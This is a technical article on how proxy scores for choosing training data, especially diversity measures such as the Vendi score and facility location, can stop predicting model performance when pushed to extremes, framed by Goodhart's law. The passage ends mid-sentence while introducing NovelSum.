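# Over-optimising proxy scores in training-data selection: when a score predicts performance only up to a peak

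## Choosing training data by a proxy, and what Goodhart's law says about it

In data selection, developers choose which of the examples they have collected a machine-learning model will learn from. For language models, these examples are mostly web text. Common Crawl, a public archive of scraped web pages, held around 250 billion pages in late 2023 and was growing by 3 to 5 billion a month, according to *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024), by Albalak, Elazar and colleagues. Much of that text is spam, boilerplate or copies of other pages. Training on all of it would be expensive and might well produce a worse model than training on part of it.

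Developers select data at more than one stage of a model's training. In pretraining, the long first stage, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text, and selection mostly means discarding material. Fine-tuning is a later, much shorter round of training on examples that suit a particular task or behaviour, and selection there more often means finding the few extra examples that will help.

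### Pool, subset, target and proxy

Developers select a subset of examples for training from a larger collection, the pool. The target is good performance from the model trained on that subset, usually measured by benchmark accuracy or loss. Benchmark accuracy is the share of questions in a fixed test that the model answers correctly. Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual next token in text held out of training, so lower is better. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, point out that models with similar loss can differ sharply in what they can do, and that developers ultimately care about performance on real tasks.

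Fan, Xian and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Selection for Large-Scale Pre-Training Data via Policy Gradient-based Mask Learning*, write the problem down formally. Simplified a little, with D for the pool, S for the number of examples to keep and A for the evaluation, the task is to find

U* = argmax A(model trained on U), over all subsets U of D with |U| = S.

Nobody can choose training data by trying every possible subset. A pool of only 100 documents has about 17 trillion different subsets of ten, and each would need its own training run. Real pools are much bigger. *AutoData* (2026) describes an automated search for recipes that select from a pool of 553 million documents and 400 billion tokens. Training even a small model on each recipe's full selection would take too much compute, so the search evaluates a recipe by training a small model on 880,000 documents sampled from that selection.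 Even then, each recipe needs four training runs with different random seeds, because the result of a single small run varies so much.

So developers put a cheaper quantity in the target's place. This is the proxy, a score f(U) that they can compute without training the model they want, and the problem becomes

U* = argmax f(U), over the same subsets.

Fan and colleagues use the same symbol, U*, for the subset with the highest proxy score and the subset that trains the best model. This convention is common and convenient, but nothing guarantees that the two subsets are the same.

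Proxies for data selection fall roughly into quality scores and diversity scores. A quality score measures a single document, for example by a classifier's estimate of the probability that it is a Wikipedia article. A quality filter keeps only the documents that score above a threshold, such as 0.9. A diversity score measures a set of documents, because how much each document adds depends on the others in the set. Two copies of an excellent article both get a high quality score, but the second copy adds almost nothing to the set's diversity.

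With either kind, developers can select more or less strictly. Raising the filter's threshold from 0.5 to 0.9, or discarding 95% of the pool instead of half, increases the optimisation pressure on the proxy.

Researchers usually justify a proxy by showing that it correlates with performance. They score a number of datasets, train a model on each, and compare the scores with the models' performance. The Pearson correlation, which is the covariance of two quantities divided by the square root of the product of their variances, runs from −1 to +1 and measures how closely the points lie along a straight line. The Spearman correlation applies the same formula to ranks, so it equals +1 whenever the two quantities put the datasets in the same order, even if the relationship is curved. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) uses Spearman to compare how small and large models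 rank datasets. It also measures how much performance a team loses if it tries only the few datasets that the proxy ranks highest, which is closer to what a developer worries about. A proxy can order most datasets correctly and still fail at the top of its range, which is where a developer who maximises it will end up.

### Goodhart's law

The general worry comes from central banking. In the early 1970s, central banks began to set monetary targets. Each chose a measure of the money supply that had until then kept a stable relationship with national income in money terms, and hence with inflation. They aimed to control income and inflation by controlling the money supply. Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, called Britain's experience with the system it adopted in 1971 "troublesome and at times unhappy".

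By 1975 many of the relationships had broken down. Some loosening was to be expected after the oil shock, but the British economist Charles Goodhart was struck that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that year, he proposed a law that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once policymakers put pressure on it "for control purposes". *Goodhart's law* (2018), his own short account, describes this as a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

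The better-known wording is Marilyn Strathern's. Strathern, an anthropologist, was writing about audit in British universities in *‘Improving ratings’*, a paper of 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." (Strathern's "target" is the thing people aim at, which in data selection is the proxy.)

Neither wording implies that the outcome gets worse. A regularity can collapse because the outcome stops improving while the score keeps climbing, which would waste effort without doing harm. Over-optimisation of training data is the stronger claim that, past some point, a higher score goes with a worse model. Whether Goodhart's law leads to over-optimisation depends on why the regularity breaks.

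### Four ways for a proxy to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) builds on Garrabrant's 2017 post *Goodhart Taxonomy* and separates four mechanisms behind the law. Its basic set-up could describe a quality filter. Someone who cannot observe the goal G observes a proxy M instead, picks a threshold c and keeps whatever has M ≥ c.

**Regressional Goodhart** comes from error in the proxy. If M equals G plus random noise, the items with the highest M are partly good and partly lucky. Suppose that documents' true quality and a classifier's errors are independent and normally distributed around zero with the same spread. A document that scores 4 then has an expected quality of 2. Raising the threshold widens the gap between score and expected quality, but expected quality still rises, at half the rate of the score. In this case there is no peak, and Garrabrant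 advises continuing to choose the highest score. But El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that further selection can become harmful if the errors have heavy enough tails.

*An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (Gao, 2021) applies the regressional label to a classifier that separates a reference collection of web text from raw Common Crawl. According to Gao, strict filtering with this classifier favours documents that superficially resemble the reference collection over documents that are truly good. The label is debatable because a consistent preference for one style of writing is not random noise and could cause harm in a different way.

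In **extremal Goodhart**, selection pushes into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two forms. In the first, the true relationship is the same everywhere but more complicated than the observed range could reveal, as when a straight line fits a short stretch of a curve. In the second, the relationship itself changes beyond some boundary, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds above its design limit.

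Diversity scores are an obvious candidate for this kind of failure. Among ordinary subsets, a more diverse one may just have fewer near-duplicates, and removing duplicates helps. Once the duplicates are gone, the score can rise further only if the subset includes odder material, and there is no reason to expect garbled text to help as removing duplicates did. *Goodhart Taxonomy* gives a geometric version. Suppose the proxy and the goal are positively correlated when plotted against each other, but only points inside a large disc centred on the average are possible. Among a few sampled points, the one with the highest proxy will probably do well on the goal too. With enough samples, the highest-proxy point will be at the far edge of the disc, where the proxy is at its maximum but the goal is only average, so selecting harder first improves the goal and then undoes the improvement. *Embedded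 Agency* (2019) relates this variant to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and notes that it is harder to anticipate than the regressional kind.

**Causal Goodhart** occurs when someone changes the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answers whose length correlates with quality only because informative answers tend to be long. Optimising for length then produces longer answers that are no better. The equivalent in data selection is a developer who notices that long documents make good training text and starts joining short ones together.

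Garrabrant's test for this variant is that it disappears when one only chooses among existing cases, so it seems not to apply when researchers select whole documents from a fixed pool. Whether it applies when they select subsets is less clear. Suppose that researchers build subsets by clustering, and that diversity and performance rise together because some subsets cover more topics. An algorithm that raises the diversity score without covering more topics would leave that shared cause unchanged.

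**Adversarial Goodhart** occurs when other people manipulate the proxy for their own benefit. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, model agents who know a published prediction formula and alter their own data, at some loss to themselves, to get a better prediction from it. Similarly, a web publisher who learns that filters favour encyclopaedic prose can write advertising in the style of an encyclopaedia entry to get it into a training set. Fresh crawls are exposed to this, while archives that predate the filter are largely safe.

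The mechanisms often occur together, and a fall in performance does not by itself reveal which of them caused it.

### One curve, three correlations

A small invented example shows how a proxy can look good, bad or useless on the same facts. Let x be the proxy and let

target = 9 − (x − 3)².

The target rises from 0 at x = 0 to 9 at x = 3, then falls back to 0 at x = 6. The peak is the proxy value at which the target is highest, here x = 3. As the proxy increases, the target rises below the peak (the rising side) and falls above it (the falling side). Over-optimisation means raising the proxy past the peak.

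Now let three teams each train models on a few datasets and compute a Pearson correlation.

| Proxy values sampled | Target values found | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0, 5, 8, 9 | about +0.96 |
| 3, 4, 5, 6 | 9, 8, 5, 0 | about −0.96 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 0, 5, 8, 9, 8, 5, 0 | 0 |

The first team would recommend the score, the second would warn against it and the third would call it irrelevant, though all three calculated correctly. Using Spearman correlation doesn't resolve the disagreement, since it gives +1, −1 and 0. A straight line through the first team's points predicts a target of 19 at x = 6, where the true value is 0.

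The correlation can be positive even when the sample extends past the peak. A team that sampled x = 0 to 5 would find a correlation of about +0.56, but its highest-scoring dataset would give a target of 5, no better than at x = 1. A scatter plot would have shown the decline. The first team's plot also hints at a peak, because its gains shrink from 5 to 3 to 1, but it would look much the same if the target levelled off without falling.

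In the toy formula, the target depends on x alone, but two real subsets can have the same score and train very different models. Performance may therefore peak at a different score, or not peak at all, depending on how the subsets were built. Direct optimisation, in which an algorithm builds a subset to maximise the score, may give a different curve from indirect sampling, in which researchers build subsets some other way and compute the score afterwards.

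### What different kinds of evidence can settle

Mathematical analysis of a score can show which examples it favours at its maximum before anyone trains a model, but not whether those examples are bad for training. Correlation studies on indirectly sampled datasets show whether the score ranks the sort of dataset that people already build, but they don't test scores beyond the sampled range. Testing those higher scores requires optimising the score directly. Bilmes, Bhatt and Das (2026) did this in *How Much Is a Dataset Worth?* and reported that the Vendi score, a measure of diversity, can predict performance poorly at high values.

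Experiments that tighten a quality filter step by step can locate a peak for one data pool, classifier and model. Repeating them with more compute or larger models tests whether the peak moves. Theory can establish which assumptions about the proxy's errors make a reversal unavoidable, but not whether real training data meet them. Reward models, reinforcement learning and search are different problems from data selection, but in some of them researchers can measure the target, or a good stand-in for it, at every level of optimisation pressure. Studies of these problems can show how common it is for performance to rise and then fall, and what shape the curve takes, but not whether a particular data score has a peak that developers would ever reach.

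## What diversity scores compute, and which examples they favour when maximised

Researchers compute a diversity score by representing each example as a vector, measuring how similar the vectors are to one another and reducing those similarities to a single number. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) catalogued 21 such scores and found one name used for different calculations and one calculation with several names. The Vendi score, its variant G-Vendi, the log-determinant and facility location matter most here because researchers have either recommended them for choosing training data or tested them near their limits.

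### Vectors, similarities and eigenvalues

The vector is usually an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that a neural network computes from a text or an image. Examples with similar content get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For n examples, these similarities fill an n × n table, the similarity matrix K, with 1s down the diagonal because every example is identical to itself.

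The eigenvalues of K/n describe how the examples spread over different directions. Each is the share of the examples' total squared length that lies along one of a set of perpendicular axes, so they are never negative and add up to 1. If all n examples point the same way, one eigenvalue is 1 and the rest are 0. If all n are perpendicular to one another, each eigenvalue is 1/n. A spectral score is any score computed from the eigenvalues.

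### The Vendi score and G-Vendi

Ecologists measure the diversity of a habitat by the exponential of the entropy of its species' proportions, which gives an effective number of species. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, put eigenvalues in place of the proportions. With λ₁, …, λₙ for the eigenvalues of K/n,

Vendi = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ), counting 0 log 0 as 0.

Two examples with a cosine similarity of 0.5 have eigenvalues 0.75 and 0.25, so their Vendi score is about 1.75. Friedman and Dieng prove that the score is 1 when all n examples are identical and reaches its maximum, n, when all are orthogonal. The score also depends on proportions, so 90 copies of one example and 10 of an unrelated one score only about 1.38.

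*Cousins Of The Vendi Score*, a follow-up from 2023, extends the score to a family with a parameter q, where q = 1 is the original. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) does this so that users can give more weight to rare items (low q) or common ones (high q). At q = 2, the eigenvalues drop out of the formula altogether:

Vendi₂ = 1 / Σ λᵢ² = n² / Σ Kᵢⱼ², with the last sum over all pairs of chosen examples.

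This formula does not use the examples left in the pool. Neither does the original score, which depends only on how the chosen examples relate to each other.

G-Vendi applies the same formula to gradients. In *Prismatic Synthesis*, Jung, Han and colleagues (2025) take a small language model with half a billion parameters and compute its loss gradient on each training example. The gradient lists how fast the loss would change as each parameter changed. They scale each gradient to length 1, then multiply it by a random matrix of +1s and −1s, which compresses it to 1,024 numbers while roughly preserving the dot products between gradients. They then compute the Vendi score of the compressed gradients.

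The score uses gradients because of a standard approximation. If a model takes one small training step on example z, its loss on another example z′ falls roughly in proportion to the dot product of the two gradients. When the gradients are orthogonal, training on one example barely changes the loss on the other. A set with many different gradient directions should therefore help with a wider range of unseen problems, and Jung and colleagues report that this diversity correlates strongly with performance on the datasets they sampled.

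The choice of vectors can change which dataset scores as more diverse. Jung and colleagues generated one set of maths problems with varied reasoning but few topics, and another with varied topics but similar reasoning. On samples of 10,000 problems, G-Vendi was higher for the set with varied reasoning (63 against 52), while Vendi on text embeddings was slightly higher for the set with varied topics (24.5 against 22.0).

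### The log-determinant

The determinant of K is the product of its eigenvalues, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. The determinant is also the square of the volume that the chosen vectors span. Two orthogonal vectors of length 1 span a square, and the area shrinks towards zero as the angle between them narrows. Bilmes and colleagues describe a box whose side lengths are the eigenvalues. The log-determinant is the logarithm of the box's volume, and Vendi measures how evenly the total length is divided among its sides.

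A single duplicate makes the volume zero and the log-determinant minus infinity. Researchers can avoid this by adding a constant t to every eigenvalue, which gives log det(tI + K), where I is the identity matrix. Raw log-determinants are comparable only between sets of the same size. In *Diversity Measurement and Subset Selection for Instruction Tuning Datasets* (2024), Dolly, a collection of 15,000 instructions, had a much larger log-determinant than other datasets cut to about 50,000 examples, but a smaller one than the same datasets cut to 15,000.

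Neither the log-determinant nor the Vendi score isolates one kind of diversity. Su and colleagues built sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences that differed in one respect at a time: the number of topics, how evenly the sentences were spread over them, or how far apart the topics were. Every measure that responded strongly to one of these also responded to at least one of the others. The log-determinant's Spearman correlation with distance between topics was +1.00 on artificial vectors but +0.24 on real sentences. Vendi's correlation on real sentences averaged +0.77 across the three kinds of diversity. The tests did not involve training a model on any of the sets.

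### Facility location

Facility location is named after the problem of siting warehouses so that every customer has one nearby. With V for the pool, A for the subset and sᵢⱼ ≥ 0 for the similarity between examples i and j,

f(A) = Σⱼ maxᵢ sᵢⱼ, for j over the whole of V and i over A.

Each pool example contributes its similarity to the nearest chosen example, so a subset scores well when most of the pool closely resembles at least one example in it.

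The score takes a lot of computation because it uses the similarity between every pair of examples in the pool. ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.28 million labelled photographs, has about 1.6 trillion such pairs. Bilmes and colleagues kept only the roughly 2,000 largest similarities for each image. Spectral scores need only a d × d matrix, where d is the length of each example's vector, regardless of the number of examples.

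### Diminishing returns and the greedy algorithm

*RD-DPP* (2023) notes that finding the subset of a fixed size with the largest determinant is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. The usual substitute is the greedy algorithm, which starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the example that raises the score most.

Greedy selection works well for scores with diminishing returns. A score f is submodular if, for any sets X ⊆ Y and any example s outside Y,

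f(X ∪ {s}) − f(X) ≥ f(Y ∪ {s}) − f(Y).

Some diversity scores are submodular, meaning that an example adds at least as much to a small set as to a larger set that contains it. Facility location has this property because a new example raises the score only through pool examples that are closer to it than to any example already selected. Bilmes and colleagues prove the same property for the logarithm of the Vendi score, as part of a general result that also covers the log-determinant.

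If a submodular score starts at zero and never falls when an example is added, greedily selecting k examples reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of OPT, the best score of any subset of size k. Adding all k members of the best subset to the current set would bring the score to at least OPT. Because returns diminish, at least one of those members, added alone, must close at least 1/k of the gap between the current score and OPT, and the greedy choice does at least as well. After k steps, the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ × OPT, which is never more than OPT/e.

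Vendi needs an adjustment before the guarantee applies, because adding an example can lower it. Two unrelated examples score 2, but adding a copy of one lowers the score to 1.89. Bilmes and colleagues show that dividing all similarities in the pool by a large enough constant makes the logarithmic version non-decreasing. This does not change the ranking of subsets of equal size. If the eigenvalues add up to c instead of 1, then −Σ λ log λ becomes c(log Vendi − log c), which increases with Vendi. The 63% guarantee then applies to this rescaled logarithm, not to the Vendi score. Nguyen and Dieng (2024), in *Quality-Weighted Vendi Scores and Their Application to Diverse Experimental Design*, use greedy selection for a related score without proving a guarantee, and report that it works well in practice.

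All of these results bound how far the greedy subset's proxy score can fall short of the best score, not how well a model trained on that subset performs. A better optimiser is useful while performance rises with the score, but past the peak it finds a worse training set.

### Choosing six examples from a hundred

A small invented pool shows how far the scores can diverge. It has 100 examples, with three groups of 30 plus 10 noise examples, such as garbled text. Examples in the same group are identical, and examples from different groups have a cosine similarity of 0.5. Each noise example is orthogonal to every other example in the pool. The task is to choose a subset of six. Coverage, the share of the three groups with at least one example in the subset, stands in for the target.

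| Six examples chosen | Vendi | Determinant | Facility location | Groups covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All from one group | 1 | 0 | 60 | one third |
| Two from each group | 2.38 | 0 | 90 | all |
| One from each group, three noise | 5.35 | 0.5 | 93 | all |
| One from each of two groups, four noise | 5.74 | 0.75 | 79 | two thirds |
| One from one group, five noise | 6 | 1 | 65 | one third |
| Six noise | 6 | 1 | 6 | none |

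In the second row, for example, dividing the 6 × 6 similarity matrix by six gives eigenvalues of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, with the rest zero. The exponential of their entropy is 2.38. For facility location, each of the 90 group examples has an identical example in the subset and contributes 1, while the 10 noise examples contribute 0.

As the Vendi score rises, the number of groups covered rises from one to all three, then falls to zero. Of the two subsets with the maximum Vendi score of 6, one covers a single group and the other covers none. The same two subsets also maximise the determinant, so it has the same problem. Changing q in the Vendi score does not help, because six orthogonal examples score 6 at every q. Coverage never falls as the facility location score rises from 6 to 93.

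Greedy selection reaches the maximum Vendi score in this pool, so the algorithm is not the cause of the poor coverage. After the first pick, adding a noise example always raises the score at least as much as adding any other example. Greedy selection on facility location first takes one example from each group, with gains of 60, 15 and 15.

It then takes three noise examples. Each adds 1 because it represents itself, whereas another copy of a group example would add nothing. The subset with the highest possible facility location score, 93, is therefore half noise. If noise harmed the model instead of just wasting a place, the subset that scores 90 might well be better, and facility location would have a peak too. This result depends on the groups containing exact copies. If each group consisted of two kinds of example, 15 of each, with a similarity of 0.8 between the kinds, an example of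 a missing kind would add 15 × 0.2 = 3, and the best six would contain no noise.

A correlation study on random subsets of this pool would have almost no data on the decline in coverage at high Vendi scores. Only subsets with at least four noise examples can score above 5.35, and a random draw of six examples contains that many about once in 1,400 draws.

The calculation proves that maximising a spectral score can reduce coverage, but not that a real model would get worse. The comparison also somewhat favours facility location, because coverage is a crude version of it.

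### Non-redundancy and representativeness

A subset is non-redundant if its members differ from one another, and representative if the pool's examples have close counterparts in it. Six noise examples are perfectly non-redundant but aren't close to anything else in the pool. Spectral scores measure only non-redundancy, as their formulas show. Facility location measures representativeness, and it discourages redundancy as a side effect, because adding a near-copy of a chosen example gives almost no pool example a closer match.

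Nguyen and Dieng had an optimiser place ten points in a square to maximise their Vendi score, which measures non-redundancy. The points spread out over the whole square, and at higher values of q they moved towards its edges. In a real pool of training data, the least typical examples lie at the edges.

For the log-determinant, a standard identity makes the preference for unusual examples explicit. Let x be the vector of a candidate example and let M be the identity matrix plus the sum of xᵢxᵢᵀ over the examples already chosen. With t = 1, adding the candidate raises the score by

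log(1 + xᵀM⁻¹x).

The quantity xᵀM⁻¹x is large when x points in a direction that the chosen examples barely cover. It is closely related to leverage, which statisticians use to find unusual points in a regression.

Unusual examples can supply what a training set lacks. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) reports that the web text selected by quality classifiers covers a narrow range of directions, because the classifiers favour documents similar to their reference texts. Sampling by leverage to counteract this improved average accuracy on seven tasks by up to 1.31% over other selection methods.

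A method that compares the subset with the pool can still select oddities. The greedy k-centre method repeatedly adds the pool example farthest from everything chosen so far, aiming to give every example a fairly close counterpart. In the invented pool, starting from a group example, it would add all ten noise examples before adding any from a second group. Each choice depends only on the worst-matched example, so one oddity can outrank a group of 30 ordinary examples. Facility location adds up the matches, so it favours the group over the oddity.

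Under a stricter definition of representativeness, the subset must contain each kind of example in the same proportion as the pool. *Rethinking Representativeness and Diversity in Dynamic Data Selection* (2026) compares its own method with greedy k-centre selection on this criterion, using a statistical distance between the subset's features and the full dataset's. Facility location does not enforce these proportions, because one example is enough to represent a group of identical examples, whether the group has 30 members or 3,000.

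Experiments on images support the distinction, though they use a non-spectral diversity score. *Learning From Less Data* (2019) compares facility location with Disparity-Min, which maximises the smallest distance between any two chosen images. On ImageNet and other datasets with many classes and little repetition, Disparity-Min tended to pick outliers, and facility location worked best. On two datasets with two classes and many similar images, Disparity-Min did better, especially with small subsets.

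*Learning From Less Data* (2018), an earlier paper with the same main title, concludes that both scores do well when the data are varied, but that Disparity-Min picks outliers and "confuses the model" when the images within a class are similar. Both papers found harmful outliers but disagree about which datasets produce them, so neither gives a dependable rule for when to expect the problem.

### Atypical, garbled and mislabelled examples

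An example can differ from the rest because it covers a rare topic, is garbled or has the wrong label. A spectral score depends only on the vectors and has no separate term for whether the difference is useful. Friedman and Dieng therefore advise using Vendi alongside a measure of quality, and Jung and colleagues warn that G-Vendi correlates with performance only when data quality is carefully controlled. *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) describes a selection method that combines uncertainty with diversity, and adds a facility location term because uncertainty and diversity can both be high for outliers.

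Dieng, one of Vendi's inventors, has also used the score to detect noise. *The Alpha-Alternator* (Rezaei and Dieng, 2025) presents a model for time series, such as recordings of brain activity, that computes the Vendi score of two overlapping stretches of a series. The model learns from each dataset whether a high score indicates noise or information. When a high score indicates noise, the model relies more on the past, and when it indicates information, the model relies more on the new measurement. The task is prediction within a series, not data selection, but it directly shows that the same rise in Vendi can mean more noise or more information.

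Whether mislabelled examples raise a gradient-based score depends on the number of classes. If a classifier has two classes and the score uses only the gradient for its last layer, that gradient is (p − y)h, where h is the vector of features that the network computes from the image, p is the predicted probability of class 1, and y is the label, 0 or 1. A wrong label changes the sign of p − y, so once the gradient is scaled to length 1, the error only reverses its direction. This doesn't change the Vendi score, even if every image in the set is mislabelled. The q = 2 formula squares the terms that change sign, and the original score depends only on the eigenvalues of K, which stay the same when a vector is reversed.

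With more than two classes, a wrong label changes the gradient's direction as well as its sign. Suppose a model has 1,000 classes, as in ImageNet, is nearly certain of the true class, and spreads the remaining probability evenly. The gradients of a correctly labelled image and a mislabelled copy then have a cosine similarity of about −0.71. This pair has a Vendi score of about 1.5, compared with 1 for two correctly labelled copies, so in this idealised case the labelling error provably makes the pair count as more diverse. It is still a conjecture that subsets of real data chosen to maximise the score contain an excess of labelling errors, but someone could check by inspecting the labels of the chosen examples.

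Diversity scores may also favour garbled text. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) describes a test for this, which shuffles the nouns or all the words in ordinary sentences and checks whether the shuffling raises a diversity score. The result depends heavily on the embedding, because the score can reflect only the differences that the embedding preserves.

### Limited dimensions and normalised gradients

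Two features of these scores might also contribute to a decline at high values. One is a limit on the number of independent directions. When similarities are dot products of vectors with d numbers each (a linear kernel), K has at most d eigenvalues above zero, however many examples there are, so Vendi cannot exceed d. For example, any set of three or more vectors spaced evenly around a circle has a Vendi score of 2. G-Vendi uses 1,024 numbers per gradient, so it cannot exceed 1,024, although Jung and colleagues describe it as unbounded. The plain determinant is zero for any subset of more than d examples, which is why *RD-DPP* restricts the size of its subsets.

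The ceiling is a mathematical fact, but its effect on training is a conjecture. Reaching it requires examples that spread equally over all d directions. Real data usually vary a great deal in some directions and very little in others, so an optimiser would have to favour examples that are strong in the little-used directions, some of which may reflect only noise. However, the scores that Jung and colleagues report for their two contrasting sets of maths problems reach only about 104 with 50,000 examples, a tenth of the maximum. If performance fell at scores like that, the ceiling alone would be a poor explanation. The explanation could be tested with a similarity function that has no such ceiling, such as the Gaussian kernel, which decreases with the distance between two vectors. If performance still declined, something other than the ceiling would have to be the cause.

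The other possible cause is the scaling of every gradient to length 1. An example the model already predicts almost perfectly has a tiny gradient, and scaling gives it the same weight as an example the model gets badly wrong. Suppose every gradient contains a random component of length 0.01. If the meaningful part has length 1, the random component makes up about 0.01% of the squared length. If the meaningful part has length 0.01, the random component makes up half. Random components in a space with many dimensions are nearly orthogonal to one another, so a subset full of tiny, rescaled gradients could get a high Vendi score for the same reason as the noise examples in the invented pool.

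The arithmetic is sound, but the claim that real gradients contain enough randomness for this to matter is a conjecture. Leaving the gradients unscaled would create the opposite problem, because the largest ones would dominate the matrix, and garbled or mislabelled examples often produce large gradients. A cleaner test would remove the examples with the smallest gradients from the pool, maximise the score again and check whether the new subset trains a better model.

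## Correlation studies: diversity scores that predict performance on sampled datasets

To test whether a diversity score predicts performance, researchers need datasets that differ in diversity and in as little else as possible. But large random subsets of one pool all get nearly the same score, as Jung and colleagues note for text and Bilmes and colleagues found for images. Researchers therefore have to build subsets that are more or less diverse than a random one, and their method determines which part of the score's range the study covers.

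### Three hundred subsets from one generator

Jung and colleagues, who presented G-Vendi at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, tested it on mathematics and on natural language inference, the task of classifying whether a premise implies a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. For each task, they used a language model with 72 billion parameters to generate a pool of 1.5 million examples. Each prompt contained five random examples from existing datasets and an instruction to write something new.

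From these pools, the researchers built 300 subsets in four ways:

- For random subsets, they sampled the pool uniformly.
- For high diversity, they grouped the pool into clusters of similar examples and sampled evenly across the clusters, so that small clusters contributed more than their share.
- For low diversity, they started with a few random examples and kept adding batches of examples whose cosine similarity to at least one member of the subset exceeded a threshold.
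- For levels in between, they mixed pairs of the other subsets at random.

They sometimes measured similarity with gradients and sometimes with text embeddings, so that the subsets would also vary on the scores being compared with G-Vendi. The subsets had 10,000, 50,000 or 100,000 examples for mathematics, and 10,000 or 50,000 for inference.

They then trained a small model on each subset, using a language model with one billion parameters for mathematics and a text classifier for inference. They tested each model on seven benchmarks that differed from the datasets behind the prompts. On each benchmark, they divided the model's accuracy by that of the same base model trained on the whole pool, then averaged the seven ratios. An average of 1 means the subset was as useful as all 1.5 million examples.

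The table gives the Spearman correlation between each score and performance. The last column is an in-distribution test because its held-out questions come from the two mathematics datasets that supplied the prompts.

| Score | Mathematics, unseen benchmarks | Inference, unseen benchmarks | Mathematics, in-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Vendi | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Entropy of the skills each problem needs | 0.81 | – | 0.70 |
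| Vendi on text embeddings | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Average distance between embeddings | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Entropy of word pairs | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Average perplexity | −0.63 | 0.60 | −0.34 |

Jung and colleagues label these as results for 100,000 examples, but that can be right only for mathematics, because their largest inference subsets had 50,000. If scores and performance are roughly normally distributed, a Spearman correlation of 0.9 means that the score puts about 86% of pairs of subsets in the right order. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a small model predicts the text, has a clearly negative correlation with performance for mathematics and a clearly positive one for inference, so a proxy that works for one task may not work for another.

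On the unseen benchmarks, performance rose fairly steadily with the G-Vendi score, and a diverse set of 10,000 problems often trained a better model than a less diverse set of 100,000. In-distribution results for the same subsets were closer to a plateau. Among subsets of 100,000, a score below about 40 went with worse performance, but above that level more diversity did not reliably help.

The correlation held when the researchers computed gradients with other models. On subsets of 10,000, it was 0.91 with another small instruction-trained model, but only 0.77 with a model that had not been instruction-trained. They also trained three different models on the same five subsets, and the more diverse subsets did better each time. Five subsets are too few to rule out that the correlation changes sign with model size.

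### How close the subsets came to the maximum

Jung and colleagues say that their sampling, unlike submodular selection, does not search for the highest or lowest possible diversity. Sampling evenly across clusters raises the diversity score by spreading the subset out, but examples are chosen at random within each cluster, so most of them are typical of their cluster. An algorithm that maximised the score would instead choose the examples that differ most from everything already chosen.

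The number of clusters determines how far sampling evenly across them goes in that direction. The invented pool from the previous section has three groups of 30 identical examples and 10 noise examples. If k-means, the usual clustering algorithm, divides this pool as well as possible into four clusters, the noise examples share one cluster and make up about a quarter of an evenly sampled subset. With 13 clusters, each noise example gets its own cluster, and noise makes up about three quarters of the subset.

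The 300 subsets show that G-Vendi ranks datasets well when they are built by random sampling, by sampling evenly across clusters or by deliberate repetition. They leave open what would happen if a developer maximised the score over the same pool. Bilmes and colleagues also question whether the subsets covered the full range of scores.

The statistics would also be poor at detecting a peak inside the sampled range. Jung and colleagues fitted a straight line and a log-linear curve to each score, neither of which can rise and then fall, and reported whichever fitted better.

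However, their case for diversity also rests on how they sampled the data. They kept every subset the same size and drew them all from the same generator and prompts, so large differences in quality are unlikely. Faulty examples may still be more common in sparse parts of the pool, but if so, diversity predicted better performance despite them.

### Generating examples for sparse regions

The researchers also used the idea behind the score to make new training data. Their method, Prismatic Synthesis, starts with an existing dataset and repeatedly clusters the examples by gradient, prompts a language model to write new ones, and keeps only those that fall in the sparser clusters. For the final datasets, they set the number of clusters to 1% of the number of examples and kept new examples only if they fell in the half of the clusters with the fewest examples.

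Starting from 94,000 mathematics problems, the method produced a dataset of a million examples, with solutions from a 32-billion-parameter model. A seven-billion-parameter model trained on it averaged 75.3% on seven hard benchmarks. OpenThinker2, a model of the same size, averaged 72.4% after training on 1.14 million examples with solutions from a 671-billion-parameter model. On natural language inference, a model trained on 515,000 generated examples averaged 74.3%, compared with 66.2% for one trained on a mixture of established datasets nearly twice as large.

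Those comparisons change several things at once, including the source of the problems and solutions. Comparing Prismatic Synthesis with simpler ways of generating data is a better test of diversity. Results from ordinary prompting, and from prompting the model to write for a randomly chosen persona, stopped improving at around 50,000 to 100,000 examples, while results from Prismatic Synthesis kept improving up to a million.

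This is good evidence that pushing a dataset towards greater gradient diversity can help. But the method pushed less hard than direct optimisation would, because it added examples to a growing dataset and never had to drop ordinary ones. The researchers also filtered for quality, keeping a mathematics problem only if at least two of three independent solutions reached the same answer. Many garbled problems would probably fail that test.

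### NovelSum and NovelSelect

Yang, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning*, went a step further by maximising the score they had validated. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on pairs of requests and responses. Their score, NovelSum, adds up the distances between the examples in a subset U, with two weights:

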